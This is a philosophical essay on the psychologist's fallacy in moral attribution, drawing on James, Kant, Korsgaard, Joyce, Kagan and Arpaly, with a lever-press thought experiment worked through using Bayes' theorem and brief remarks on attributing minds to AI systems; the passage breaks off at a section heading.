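# The psychologist's fallacy in moral attribution: what moral-looking behaviour shows about the agent

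## What the psychologist's fallacy is, and how it applies to moral conduct

The psychologist's fallacy is the mistake of confusing one's own view of a mental state with what that state contains for the one who has it. The American philosopher and psychologist William James named it in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), with in mind the errors his colleagues made when they described thoughts and perceptions. People can make the same mistake when they describe conduct in moral terms. When a dog lies down beside a crying child, a toddler hands back a dropped toy, or a chatbot urges a user to be honest with a friend, observers readily call the behaviour kind or principled because those words would fit an adult who did the same.

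Moral-looking conduct is behaviour that an observer would take to be morally motivated, whatever caused it. The observer can over-attribute, crediting the agent with inner states it lacks, or under-attribute, denying it states it has. Whether the agent has those states affects whom people praise and blame. It may also affect what humans owe to other creatures, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) notes in its survey of the debate about animals.

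### James's text

James described the psychologist's work as involving four things: the psychologist, the thought under study, the object of that thought, and reality as the psychologist knows it. Suppose grey looks green to someone under certain conditions. To call this an illusion, a psychologist has to compare the real colour with the perception, and so has to stand outside the perception. James thought this was true even of a psychologist examining his own mind. The psychologist's fallacy is "the confusion of his own standpoint with that of the mental fact" he is reporting on.

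James blamed the fallacy partly on ordinary language. People have hardly any way to name a thought except by its object, such as "the thought of a house" or "the thought of several houses". The psychologist also knows the house, in his own way and usually in more detail, and he slips into assuming that the thinker's thought presents it in the same way. James made a similar complaint against the English followers of Locke and Hume, who assumed that a thought of several distinct things must consist of several distinct bits of thought, as though a thought had to have the same structure as its object.

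A second variety of the fallacy is to assume that a mental state includes awareness of everything an outsider can truly report about it. A person who has a thought is aware of its content, but a psychologist studying it from outside also knows other things, such as how the thought relates to the brain and to other facts in the world. James warned against attributing this extra knowledge to the thought itself, or "foisting into its own ken matters that are only there for ours".

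A person can commit either variety of the fallacy when describing his own mind. James pointed out that the state of saying "I feel angry" differs from the anger of a moment before, and that naming the anger takes away some of its force. A man describing his own anger can therefore confuse his standpoint while describing it with his standpoint while angry.

A few pages before naming the fallacy, James discussed what he called the comparative method, by which psychologists study animals, infants and foreign peoples to learn where the features of the adult mind come from. He called interpreting such minds "wild work", in which the investigator's personal bias largely determines the conclusion. In both of his examples, observers deny that others have some mental trait. They report that people whom he called "savages" have no moral or religious feeling because those people's actions shocked them.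 They also assume that a child lacks self-consciousness because he speaks of himself in the third person. James did not label these cases the psychologist's fallacy, but they have the same structure, because the observer mistakes his own reaction for a fact about someone else's mind. Here the result is under-attribution.

James also observed that people tend to assume a word names some definite thing, and to overlook what would otherwise be plain when they have no word for it. English has "compassion" for a human feeling but no special word for whatever a rat undergoes when another rat squeals. An observer may stretch "compassion" to cover the rat, or may conclude from the missing word that the rat undergoes nothing of interest. James offered no rule for avoiding these errors. He recommended using comparative observations to test a hypothesis one already has, and otherwise being as shrewd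 and candid as possible.

### Later definitions, and the step to morals

Later writers narrowed the idea. One dictionary defined the fallacy as reading into another mind what is true of one's own, "especially of reading into lower minds what is true of higher". In another version, an experimenter expects a subject to respond to a stimulus or an order as the experimenter would. These definitions describe a confusion between two minds rather than two standpoints, so they exclude a man who misdescribes his own anger. They also exclude a traveller who finds a foreign custom shocking and concludes that its followers have no moral feeling, since he has read nothing into them. The narrow fallacy amounts to a warning against over-attribution, close to Morgan's canon, the rule not to explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty where a lower one will do. James's wider version fits moral cases better,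 because observers of moral conduct attribute both too much and too little to the agent.

James wrote about percepts, thoughts and concepts, and did not apply the term "psychologist's fallacy" to moral conduct. Extending it to moral attribution is fairly natural, though, and each of his two varieties has a moral counterpart. In the first, an observer knows that a situation involves suffering and relief, and supposes that the agent's state presents it that way, when the agent may have registered only a loud noise and a way to end it. The second is harder to notice. When an agent really is moved by another's pain, the observer recognises this motive as compassion, thinks well of it, and then supposes that the agent also recognises it as compassion, or as good. That further claim needs its own evidence. An observer can also misuse the distinction between having a motive and recognising it, by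 reasoning that an agent with no idea of compassion cannot have been moved by another's pain.

Other writers of the period made similar points. An 1894 essay on moral training in *Popular Science Monthly* held that a child cannot see in an act all that an adult sees in it. When a small boy tells a false story about a broken vase, an adult sees a lie and understands how lies damage trust, but the boy may see only a way to avoid a scolding. Two years later the American philosopher John Dewey described the related mistake of reading a feature of a finished outcome back into the process that led to it. Observers often do this in moral attribution. When someone ends up better off, they suppose that the agent intended that person's good from the start.

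Recent work on AI describes similar errors in different terms. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes an "AI Consciousness Fallacy", in which people see that a system can fill the role of a conscious subject, in its words, behaviour or design, and treat this as evidence that a conscious subject is present. The paper leaves open the possibility of engineered consciousness and objects only to making this inference without an argument. It concerns consciousness rather than morals, but the faulty inference is the same. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) names two opposite errors. "Artificial mind projection" is crediting a system with human-like emotions, suffering or moral status merely because its behaviour is fluent. "Artificial mind blindness" is failing to recognise psychological organisation in a system because it differs from a biological mind.

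### The argument in steps

Imagine an agent in one room and another creature crying in the next. The agent presses a lever and the cries stop. The agent might be a rat, a two-year-old or a robot. At least four different things could have moved it:

- It wanted quiet.
- It wanted company, and had learned that the lever opens the door between the rooms.
- The other's distress moved it, and it wanted that distress to end.
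- It judged that it ought to help.

The argument about moral attribution then runs as follows.

1. An observer sees the press, hears the cries stop, and classes the act as moral: the agent helped someone in distress.
2. Any of the four inner states could produce that same press, and two of them involve no regard for the other's welfare.
3. The press alone therefore does not settle which state was present.
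4. An observer who credits the agent with a moral state on the strength of the press alone has supplied that state from his own view of the scene.

This conclusion is about the inference and does not show that the agent lacked concern. Someone who concludes that the agent wanted only quiet, merely because that motive is possible, makes the same mistake in the other direction.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which real cases support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions experiments in which rhesus monkeys went without food after learning that taking it gave another monkey an electric shock. The monkeys may have cared about the other's predicament, or they may have found its reaction to the shock more unpleasant than hunger, which is another form of the wish for quiet. The same entry reports that participants in the debate generally assume behaviour needs the right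 psychology behind it to count as moral, since nobody would regard a mindless automaton as a moral creature.

The right psychology is still in dispute, but Dewey's early and demanding account in *The Study of Ethics* (1894) illustrates how little a single lever press shows about it. Dewey held that an act has moral meaning only if it expresses the agent's character. The agent must know what it is doing and have some end in view. It must also have an interest in the act, which he remarked a reasoning automaton might lack even if it had the knowledge. Both the knowledge and the interest must come from a settled disposition rather than be momentary. Dewey also counted the consequences of an act as part of the agent's conduct only so far as the agent had reason to expect them. By this standard, relieving the other creature's distress is part of what the agent did only if the agent had some inkling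 that the lever would do so. The observer has watched the whole sequence and knows about the relief whether or not the agent expected it.

The third step of the argument also holds for adults. A grown man who presses the lever could have wanted quiet, and James himself asked who knows, of many actions, from what motive he did them, or whether he had any motive at all. Yet few people conclude that nobody knows anything about their neighbours' motives. Observers have more evidence about an adult, who can explain himself, imperfectly, and who has a history of other acts and a body and upbringing much like their own. Some of this evidence is missing for a rat or an infant. A language model can produce an explanation, but it counts for less because the model learned from human writing in which people explain themselves morally. This is part of what researchers call the facsimile problem, the difficulty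 of telling moral reasoning from an imitation of it.

Some philosophers would deny that there is a hidden state behind the press, and would say that being moved by another's distress is simply a tendency to behave in certain ways. The argument still holds on this view. A tendency covers what the agent would do in many circumstances, including if the victim were different, if pressing were worse for the agent, or if there were an easier way to stop the noise, so a single press is compatible with all four tendencies.

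### The basic terms

A moral concept is an idea, such as right, wrong, duty or fairness, that an agent can apply to acts. Of the four possible lever-pressers, only the one that judges it ought to help needs such a concept. An agent has a moral motive when it is moved by what makes an act right, such as another's suffering, whether or not it thinks of the act as right. The lever-presser moved by the other's distress has a moral motive in this sense, though it may have no moral concepts. The main philosophical dispute in this area is whether a moral motive without moral concepts is enough to make an agent's conduct moral.

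Others can properly hold a moral agent responsible, and praise or blame it, for what it does. Being a moral agent therefore requires more than having a moral motive. Mark Rowlands, a philosopher who writes on animals, uses the term "moral subject" for a creature that sometimes acts for moral reasons but isn't responsible for its acts.

Emotional contagion is automatically catching another's emotion, as when one baby's crying sets off a second baby. Sympathetic concern is caring about another's welfare, whether or not one shares the other's feeling. A calm nurse may feel none of a patient's fear and still want the patient to get better. The difference matters for the lever because an agent that has caught the other's distress may press simply to relieve its own, which is a special case of wanting quiet. "Empathy" is a looser term, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a general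 label for the processes by which one comes to share, simulate, imagine or understand another's emotional state. The encyclopedia also points out that sharing a bad feeling need not bring sympathy, for instance when one thinks the sufferer deserves it.

Altruism also has two senses, which people often confuse. Psychological altruism is helping another for the other's sake. Biological altruism is raising another's reproductive fitness at a possible cost to one's own, whatever the motive. A parent who acts out of concern for its offspring is altruistic in the psychological sense but not in the biological one. A creature that helps an unrelated neighbour in order to get help back later may be biologically altruistic without an altruistic motive. So a biologist who establishes that lever-pressing in some species is biologically altruistic has not yet shown which of the four states produces it.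 People have long debated whether even human beings are ever psychological altruists.

The word "moral" has a descriptive and a normative sense. In the descriptive sense, a person's or group's morality is the code of conduct or values they hold or practise, whether good or bad. In the normative sense, morality is the correct or best-justified values, and to call someone moral is to say that they live up to them. The question "Are animals moral?" can use either sense. A creature with moral capacities in the descriptive sense could still behave abominably, and a pleasant, helpful creature could have no such capacities. Popular writing about heroic animals tends to confuse the two senses, treating praiseworthy behaviour as a sign of moral thought.

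Some of the disagreement over whether animals are moral is about words. In *Animal Morality* (2017), Fitzpatrick considered what people might require of a moral psychology, such as making moral judgements, internalising norms or acting for moral reasons, and argued that the core of the debate about animals is largely terminological. Two researchers can agree that a rat presses a lever because another rat's distress moves it, and still disagree over whether to call the rat moral. But to agree on why the rat pressed the lever, they must first establish which inner state was present, and choosing a definition of "moral" doesn't help them do that.

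### How much an observation can change belief

Since the press alone does not settle the matter, one can ask how far it should shift an observer's opinion. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer. Let *p* be the observer's initial probability that the agent acted from concern, *a* the probability of the observed behaviour if it did, and *b* the probability of that behaviour under a rival cause. If these two causes are the only candidates, the revised probability of concern is

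*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*. Behaviour that an observer would expect from a concerned agent is weak evidence of concern if the observer would expect it almost as much from the rival cause.

As an illustration, suppose the observer starts with even odds between concern and a wish for quiet. A concerned agent would press the lever with probability 0.8, and an agent that wants quiet would press it with probability 0.6. If the agent presses it, the probability of concern rises only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57.

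Now suppose the observer adds a door that the agent can easily shut to block out the cries, although the other creature goes on suffering behind it. An agent that wants quiet would normally shut the door, and would press the lever with a probability of only 0.1. A concerned agent would still press with probability 0.8. If the agent presses, the probability of concern rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. The act looks the same as before and may be no more touching to a casual observer, but it is much stronger evidence of concern because an agent that wants quiet would be unlikely to press. If the agent does not press, the probability of concern falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.18.

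The starting point matters as well. These are the revised probabilities for three observers who begin with different opinions:

| Initial probability of concern | After the plain press (0.8 against 0.6) | After the press with the door available (0.8 against 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

A sceptic and an enthusiast who watch the plain press still disagree about as much as they did before, and the behaviour fits what each of them already thought. This may be why anecdotes about kind animals so rarely change anyone's mind.

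Repeated plain presses add little evidence after the first few, because they are not independent of one another. An agent that dislikes noise enough to press the lever on Monday will very probably press it on Tuesday, so the next press soon becomes about equally likely under both explanations. If each press were independent evidence with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, ten in a row would raise an observer's probability from 0.5 to about 0.95. An observer usually learns more from a trial in changed circumstances than from another in the same ones.

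The calculation also assumed a single rival explanation, but the lever example has three. Suppose the observer gives each of the four inner states an initial probability of 0.25, and the agent presses the lever even though it could have shut the door. If an agent that wanted quiet would do this with probability 0.1, and an agent in any of the other three states with probability 0.8, the probability of the wish for quiet drops to 0.04. The probability that the agent was moved by the other's distress rises only to 0.32, the same as for wanting company and for judging that one ought to help, because the test gives strong evidence against only the wish for quiet. To test for the wish for company, the observer could arrange for the lever to release the other creature into a third room, out of the agent's reach. Distinguishing an agent moved by distress from one that judges it ought to help is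 more difficult, because both will help on most occasions. The observer would need a case where one state is present without the other, such as when a victim's distress does not move the agent but the agent helps anyway.

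## The case that moral conduct needs moral concepts and reflection

Many philosophers have held that, of the four agents that might press the lever, only the one that judges it ought to help acts morally. They can grant that another agent presses out of real concern, but they deny that kind feeling alone makes conduct moral.

### Kant's shopkeeper

The best-known example comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper serves his customers honestly, charging everyone, even a child, the same price. Where there is a lot of trade, a prudent shopkeeper does this because it is profitable, so Kant saw no reason to conclude that the man acts from principles of honesty. The shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty, but he acts from duty only if he charges the same price because it is his duty.

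The shopkeeper is an easy case because his motive is selfish. Kant then considered people who enjoy spreading happiness, with no thought of vanity or gain. Their conduct, he wrote, deserves praise and encouragement but has no true moral worth. He put their motive on a level with the love of honour, which sometimes happens to serve the common good. These people have a moral motive in the sense defined earlier, because the good of others moves them. But Kant required the agent to act on the thought that the act is right.

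Kant's reason was partly about reliability. When conduct agrees with the moral law for some other reason, he thought, the agreement is "contingent and precarious", because the same motive will at other times produce wrong acts. A teacher who cannot bear to see a student cry may comfort the student, or may give the student a higher mark than the work earned. A sense of duty can also go wrong, as when someone conscientiously persecutes heretics. This worried Kant less than it might have, because he thought ordinary people distinguish right from wrong very well once they attend to the principle they already use.

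Kant then altered the case of the sympathetic helper. Grief has left the man unmoved by other people's troubles, but he tears himself out of this state and helps because he ought to. Kant said the act now has genuine moral worth for the first time. Like the door in the lever experiment, the change removes a rival motive to find out whether the agent would still act. Kant observed that when people both want to do something and have a duty to do it, it is much harder to notice which of the two moved them, so he need not be read as recommending coldness.

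Outside a thought experiment, nobody can rule out every rival motive. Kant admitted that we cannot be completely certain from experience that anyone has ever acted purely from duty. Someone may examine himself closely and find no other motive strong enough to explain his sacrifice, but hidden self-love may still have been the real cause, and people like to think better of themselves than they deserve. By Kant's standard, then, we cannot be certain of another person's motives or our own, any more than we can of a monkey's.

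Kant denied that we can be certain of people's motives, but some evidence about them can still be better than other evidence. A shopkeeper who keeps to his price when he could cheat a passing stranger gives more evidence of honesty than one who keeps to it in a crowded market. Psychologists have since used the same idea in experiments on adults. Kant also didn't think the doubt counted against the moral standard itself. He wrote that people owe each other honesty in friendship even if there has never been an honest friend.

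### Korsgaard's normative self-government

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard developed Kant's standard into an account of what an agent has to do inwardly. Biologists commonly claim that the altruism of apes contains the rudiments of morality. Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, replied that those who do neglect "normative self-government", the capacity to do something because one thinks one ought to. According to Emilian Mihailov, she calls their explanations "content based" because they define morality by outcomes such as helping, sharing and reconciliation. She thinks morality depends on the form of the motivation, which can differ between two agents with the same kindly aim.

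Normative self-government has three steps.

1. **The agent becomes aware of its motive.** An animal that wants the cries to stop is aware of the cries, but it need not be aware of wanting anything. In a passage that Nelson, in *Kantian Animal Moral Psychology*, quotes, Korsgaard says an animal's attitudes are invisible to it because they are "a lens through which she sees the world". A frightened deer is aware of something to run from, whereas a frightened person can also notice the fear. Whether such noticing requires conscious experience is a separate dispute.
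2. **The agent asks whether the motive is a reason to act.** Once a person has noticed a desire, she can hold off and ask whether to do what it prompts. Thomas Nagel, in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, quotes Korsgaard's remark that the capacity to attend to our own mental activities is also a capacity "to call them into question". Nagel adds that awareness alone would not be enough for this, and that the further element is a kind of freedom.
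3. **The agent acts on the answer.** The conclusion itself has to move her. A woman who decides that she ought to keep a promise, but keeps it only because a friend is watching, has made a judgement without governing herself by it.

Kant illustrated his procedure for the second step with a man in trouble who is tempted to make a promise he does not mean to keep. The man first states the principle he would be acting on, which is to make a false promise when he needs to get out of trouble. He then asks whether he could want everyone to act on it. He finds that he could not, because people would stop believing promises and a false one would no longer get anybody out of trouble. Kant distinguished this from asking whether the lie might later damage people's trust in him, which is a question of prudence.

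In the lever example, an agent that governs itself hears the cries, notices that it wants to press the lever, and asks whether the other's distress is a good reason to do so. Usually it is. But suppose the cries come from a patient whose wound a doctor is cleaning, and pressing the lever would stop the treatment. An agent with only sympathy would press it in both cases, while an agent that can question its sympathy can hold back in the second. This is probably the best practical argument that reflection adds something to kindness.

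Korsgaard (2011) argues in *Interacting with Animals* that humans have duties to other animals, including those without this capacity, because things can go well or badly for them just as they can for people. Her requirement for acting morally does not settle whom it is wrong to hurt.

Nelson objects to how Kantians apply this account to animals. In outline, they argue that rationality is necessary and sufficient for morality, that animals are not rational, and that animals are therefore not moral. Nelson thinks this argument uses "rationality" in two senses. Kant tied morality to free choice, which people must assume they have when they deliberate but which no study of causes and effects could detect. If rationality means this freedom, nobody can know that animals lack it. If it means a psychological ability that scientists can test for, Kant could not have considered it sufficient for morality.

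A follower of Korsgaard can avoid the ambiguity by dropping the claim that the psychological ability to question one's motives is sufficient and saying only that it is necessary. The argument is then valid, but the follower has to defend that premise without relying on Kant's theory of freedom, and the claim about animals becomes an empirical one. There is little evidence on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions studies in which monkeys and dolphins monitor their own uncertainty, but this falls well short of asking whether one's motives are good.

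### Aristotle, Hume and Smith

Some philosophers outside the Kantian tradition also require reflection. According to the encyclopedia's account of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that an act is virtuous only if the agent knows that it is virtuous, chooses it because it is virtuous, and acts from a stable trait of character. A soldier who stays at his post because he has not noticed the enemy lacks the knowledge. One who notices and stays for the pay has chosen the act for the wrong reason, and one who stays on a whim lacks the character. Dewey later set much the same requirements. Aristotle also required practical wisdom, the ability to tell when one's inclinations point the right way. He expected a good person to enjoy acting well, so his conditions do not depend on Kant's doubts about inclination.

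The philosopher Beth Dixon grants that animals can feel compassion, but only in a "thin", nonmoral sense. In her view, moral compassion includes a judgement about whether the feeling fits its object, for instance whether the sufferer deserves kindness.

More surprisingly, David Hume and Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers who based morality on feeling, make a similar demand. Hume thought that moral sense begins with sharing the pleasures and pains of people close to us, and he was willing to grant animals this tendency. But sympathy is stronger for a brother than for a stranger, and self-interest distorts it further. A man may hate an enemy's courage because it threatens him. To judge that courage morally, he has to try to take what Hume called the general point of view, which excludes his own stake in the matter. Hume therefore denied that animals have a sense of virtue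 or vice.

Smith described the correction as an effort of imagination, in which a person combines the perspectives of others until his feeling approximates that of an impartial observer. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, summarises the British moralists' general position as the view that an act is right if people would approve of it under idealised conditions, including full knowledge and freedom from bias. A bystander who feels sorry for her cousin after a lost fight has only the raw feeling. To reach a moral judgement by this standard, she has to find out who started the fight and ask whether she would feel the same about a stranger.

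Some scientists who write warmly about animal kindness accept a version of this view. The primatologist Frans de Waal was reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being, because he found little evidence that animals judge conduct that does not affect them. Flack and de Waal (2000), in *Being Nice Is Not a Building Block of Morality*, divide human morality into a layer of sentiments and a layer of judgement and reasoning. They look in other primates for the building blocks of the first layer, by which they mean capacities such as empathy and perspective-taking rather than pleasant behaviour, since the empathy that helps one animal share food can help another deceive.

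These corrections make moral feelings more trustworthy, but an uncorrected feeling may still be a moral one. A father who condemns another child for hitting but excuses his own is biased, yet he is making a moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the more general worry that philosophers may have mistaken what justifies moral attitudes for a condition of having any. Hume's defenders can instead require only that someone making a moral judgement understand a charge of bias and be disposed to answer it. The father meets this requirement, but a creature for which bias could never be a fault does not, so by this standard it isn't making moral judgements.

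### Joyce on inhibitions and prohibitions

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce drew a simpler distinction, between inhibition and prohibition. He imagined a community of people whom natural selection has made friendly and peaceable. They do not kill or steal, because they have no wish to and the idea repels them. These people have a strong inhibition, but Joyce argued that they may still lack the concept of a prohibition, which is that one must not do something, whatever one wants.

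The difference between not wanting to steal and recognising a prohibition on stealing shows when desires change. If one of these people woke up wanting to steal, he would have no inhibition left and would see no reason not to. His neighbours might be frightened or sad about what he did, but they would not think that he had done wrong or deserved punishment. Someone who recognises a prohibition believes that it still binds him when he feels like breaking it, and that it binds other people too.

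Joyce had an evolutionary reason for doubting that sociable animals have more than inhibitions. If animals that avoid harming their companions leave more offspring, natural selection can produce that behaviour through a strong aversion to harming companions, or affection for them, without a judgement that harm is wrong. Fear of retaliation can also restrain an animal without any thought that the retaliation would be deserved. So the rhesus monkeys that went hungry rather than shock another monkey may have had a very powerful inhibition. They may also have judged that shocking it was prohibited, but their behaviour can be explained without that judgement. Fitzpatrick therefore places Joyce with those who find only the precursors of morality in other species.

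*What Are Moral Reasons?* (Darwall, 2017) draws a related distinction between having a moral reason and being under an obligation. A person may have excellent moral reasons to give half her income to charity, but if she gives a tenth, she has not necessarily done anything blameworthy. Darwall ties obligation to accountability. An animal that responds to another's need responds to something of moral importance, but it may have no idea that anyone could hold it to account for failing to respond.

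### Kagan on guilt and language

If prohibitions affect behaviour, guilt should be one of the effects. The developmental psychologist Jerome Kagan (2004) argued in *The Uniquely Human in Human Nature* that chimpanzees cannot feel guilt. In his view, an agent feels guilty only if it reflects on a past act that hurt someone, realises that it could have held back, and recognises that it was the cause. He noted that de Waal had conceded never seeing a guilty chimpanzee.

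Kagan placed guilt within a larger set of abilities. Human and chimpanzee infants are much alike at the end of their first year, he wrote, but over the next two years children acquire four things that chimpanzees never do:

- They infer a range of thoughts and feelings in others.
- They use a language with grammar, whose categories can group things that look nothing alike.
- They understand good, bad, right and wrong, and have a distinct feeling when they break a rule or think of breaking it.
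- They become aware of some of their own intentions and feelings.

These abilities work together. When a mother screams because a door has closed on her hand, her two-year-old connects the scream with pain the child has felt before and may run over to hug her. Language later lets the child group a shove, a lie and a broken promise under the word "bad". Kagan thought that people then extend their moral ideas in three directions: to standards for everyone, to the obligations of particular roles such as being a grandmother, and, from about seven or eight, to ideals such as the perfect friend. He also pointed out that people get angry when they see a stranger break a standard that they themselves believe in. He claimed that no ape would show anger at seeing an unfamiliar animal take food from another, unless the victim was its kin.

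In *Three Unresolved Issues in Human Morality* (2018), Kagan described moral development as beginning with processes that apes also have, to which humans add language, inference, shame and guilt. This is compatible with much of what de Waal says about the building blocks of morality. They disagree about what to call the early processes and about some of the facts.

Kagan was sometimes too confident about the facts. In an earlier exchange he had claimed that chimpanzees share food only under pressure and would not jump into a cold lake to save another. Flack and de Waal replied that chimpanzees share through a mesh partition, where nobody can attack them for refusing, and that the most generous are often dominant animals with little to fear. They also cited Jane Goodall's account of an adult male who drowned trying to rescue an infant, although chimpanzees cannot swim. These cases count against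 Kagan's low opinion of chimpanzee kindness but not against his argument about guilt, because an animal can die for another without being able to reproach itself when it fails to help. De Waal had never seen a guilty chimpanzee, but this is poor evidence that none exists, since guilt has no agreed outward sign in the species. Kagan's argument therefore depends mostly on his analysis of what guilt requires and his low estimate of what chimpanzees can remember and understand about themselves.

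### Children, followers and unthinking rescuers

Critics complain that this view over-intellectualises morality. People admire a passer-by who jumps straight into a river to save a drowning child, and would hardly think better of him if he had first stopped to examine his motives. Young children can be kind, and many adults seldom question their inclinations. A standard for moral conduct that excludes all of these people is probably too demanding.

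The objection is weaker for children than it looks. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development* reports that three- and four-year-olds typically say hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it and adults allowed it, and cite the harm it does. These children seem to have Joyce's idea of a prohibition. Kagan dated an understanding of right and wrong to the third year, and Kant thought that even moderately young children feel the force of an upright act done with no hope of gain. Korsgaard's standard is harder to meet, though. A four-year-old can say that hitting is wrong without being able to ask whether her own wish to hit gives her a reason to do it, so Korsgaard may have to exclude children whom Joyce would include.

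Defenders of this view can accept that it excludes babies and adults with severe cognitive disabilities, since people do not ordinarily blame them anyway. Excluding ordinary adults is harder to defend. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* describes how Korsgaard treats Harriet Smith, a young woman in Jane Austen's *Emma* who lets Emma Woodhouse guide her. Korsgaard holds that Harriet does not act autonomously, and that an agent acts morally only when it acts autonomously. Harriet is an adult of normal intelligence. If she does not act morally, neither do many other people who do what their families or friends expect of them.

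A different defence of the rescuer is that he needs the capacity to reflect but need not use it every time. Fluent speakers follow rules of grammar without reciting them, and Kant similarly said that ordinary moral thought uses the moral principle as its standard without putting it in abstract terms. In *Sorell vs Rowlands*, Tom Sorell argues that moral behaviour has to come from certain kinds of reason, such as that someone will otherwise be badly hurt, but that the agent need not be able to articulate the reason. Dragging a man out of the line of fire is moral if the aim is to spare him injury, but not if the aim is to shoot him oneself and collect a hitman's reward.

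The problem with this defence is that an agent can have a capacity without using it. Suppose a woman and her dog both plunge into the water after a child, moved by the same alarm for the child. If her act is moral and the dog's is not, merely because she can reflect on other days, then the difference lies in something that did nothing to bring about the rescue. An unused capacity doesn't meet Sorell's own condition that the reason must produce the behaviour. The cheerful helper in Kant and Harriet Smith in Korsgaard can both reflect, but neither philosopher thinks this makes their conduct moral.

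In a better version of the argument, the capacity for reflection affects what the woman does. Her earlier reflections may have shaped her habits, as Aristotle's account of settled character suggests. Her judgement may also act as a check, so that she would hold back if she saw that the child was only playing, or that a lifeguard had already reached him and she would be in the way. An agent driven by alarm alone would lack these features, and an observer could look for them by varying the circumstances. But a trained dog also holds back on some cues. The defender has to show that when the woman holds back, she responds to reasons as reasons, which is much harder to observe than the holding back. This version also still excludes the warm-hearted man who has never examined his warmth and would have jumped in regardless. Kant accepted that exclusion, but most people would not.

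The appeal to capacity works better for agents than for acts. Whether others can fairly hold the woman responsible depends on what she was able to consider, including what she did not stop to consider, so her standing capacity to reflect matters even when she doesn't use it. (Rowlands disputes this too, arguing that reflecting on a motive need not give anyone control over it.) But if the child's danger moved her to jump, she had a moral motive when she jumped, and her ability to reflect on it afterwards does not explain the jump.

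## The case that an agent can act morally without moral concepts

The woman who jumps into the river would presumably say afterwards that she did the right thing, but philosophers who think that moral conduct needs no such judgement often start from a rescuer who would not say so. In Mark Twain's novel *Huckleberry Finn* (1884), a white boy from Missouri travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him. Everyone he knows treats slaves as property, so he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed him. He decides to turn Jim in and paddles off to do it. Two men hunting for runaways then ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, finds he can't, and says the man is white. He goes back to the raft believing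 that he has done wrong.

### Huckleberry Finn and moral worth

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Jonathan Bennett (1974) read the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By sympathy he meant any kind of fellow-feeling, which he insisted is not a judgement about what one ought to do. He noticed that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in, and that Huck has only feelings against it. When his conscience troubles him, Huck can't say what Miss Watson ever did to deserve his helping Jim escape. But when Jim calls him the best friend he ever had, Huck feels sick and paddles more slowly.

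Bennett did not conclude that feelings are the better guide, since a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor may do wrong if she gives in to her sympathy. He thought people need principles for the times when their sympathies fail, and that they should also question their principles when their sympathies conflict with them. Huck never questions his principles. It does not occur to him that slavery might be wrong, so he decides to stop bothering about right and wrong altogether.

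If Huck merely had a soft heart, Kant's complaint about the cheerful helper seems to apply to him, since his feelings happened to lead him to the right act. Nomy Arpaly, in *Moral Worth* (2002), argues that he may deserve more credit. An act's moral worth is how much praise or blame the agent deserves for it, which is separate from whether the act is right. Kant's shopkeeper does the right thing by charging fair prices, but he earns no praise because his fairness seems accidental. Arpaly argues that it is accidental because what attracts him to fair pricing has nothing to do with what makes it right. The unreliability of the profit motive can't be the explanation, since his fairness would still seem accidental in an economy where that motive always led to fair prices. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to be reading a fine novel. She concludes that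 an agent deserves praise for a right act when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right.

In Arpaly's view the agent need not recognise these reasons as moral. She first argues that wanting to do right is not enough to deserve praise. Ron, an extremist, believes killing is wrong only when the victim is Jewish. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He does the right thing for a reason that has no moral relevance, and he deserves no praise.

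Arpaly uses Huck Finn to argue that a person can deserve moral praise without wanting to do right. On her reading, Huck spends his days with Jim and sees that they share a language, a stock of knowledge and many superstitions. Without ever thinking it through, he comes to perceive Jim as a person like himself, and at one point finds himself apologising to him. If this perception makes him unable to betray Jim, then he acts because Jim is a person, which is also what makes the act right. Arpaly contrasts this with a Huck who helps because of some "purely atavistic mechanism", like the human tendency to favour creatures with big eyes. This second Huck would deserve no praise, because he would not be acting for reasons at all.

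Arpaly's later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, offers a test to distinguish the two kinds of good person. Diana cares about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Deirdre cares about the things that make acts right, such as other people's wellbeing. A clever book convinces them both that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, while Deirdre still refuses. Diana resembles the agent in the lever example that judges it ought to help, and Deirdre resembles the agent moved by the other's distress. The test works only on agents that an argument can persuade, so it can't be used on rats.

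Arpaly also argues that giving both women credit cannot settle the dispute. If wanting to do right is enough to earn esteem, then a person who does wrong while honestly believing it right should escape blame, because she acted from the motive that earns esteem. Moral ignorance would then excuse her just as factual ignorance does. But factual ignorance can remove esteem as well as blame. Eve is not to blame if she gives Sasha poison that she honestly takes for vitamins, and she deserves no esteem if she gives him vitamins that she takes for poison. By the same reasoning, Huck would deserve no esteem, because he believed he was doing wrong. Some philosophers will doubt that the two kinds of ignorance are so alike. The argument also concerns only esteem, so even if Huck deserved none, Jim's humanity could still have been what moved him.

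### Must the agent know that the act is right?

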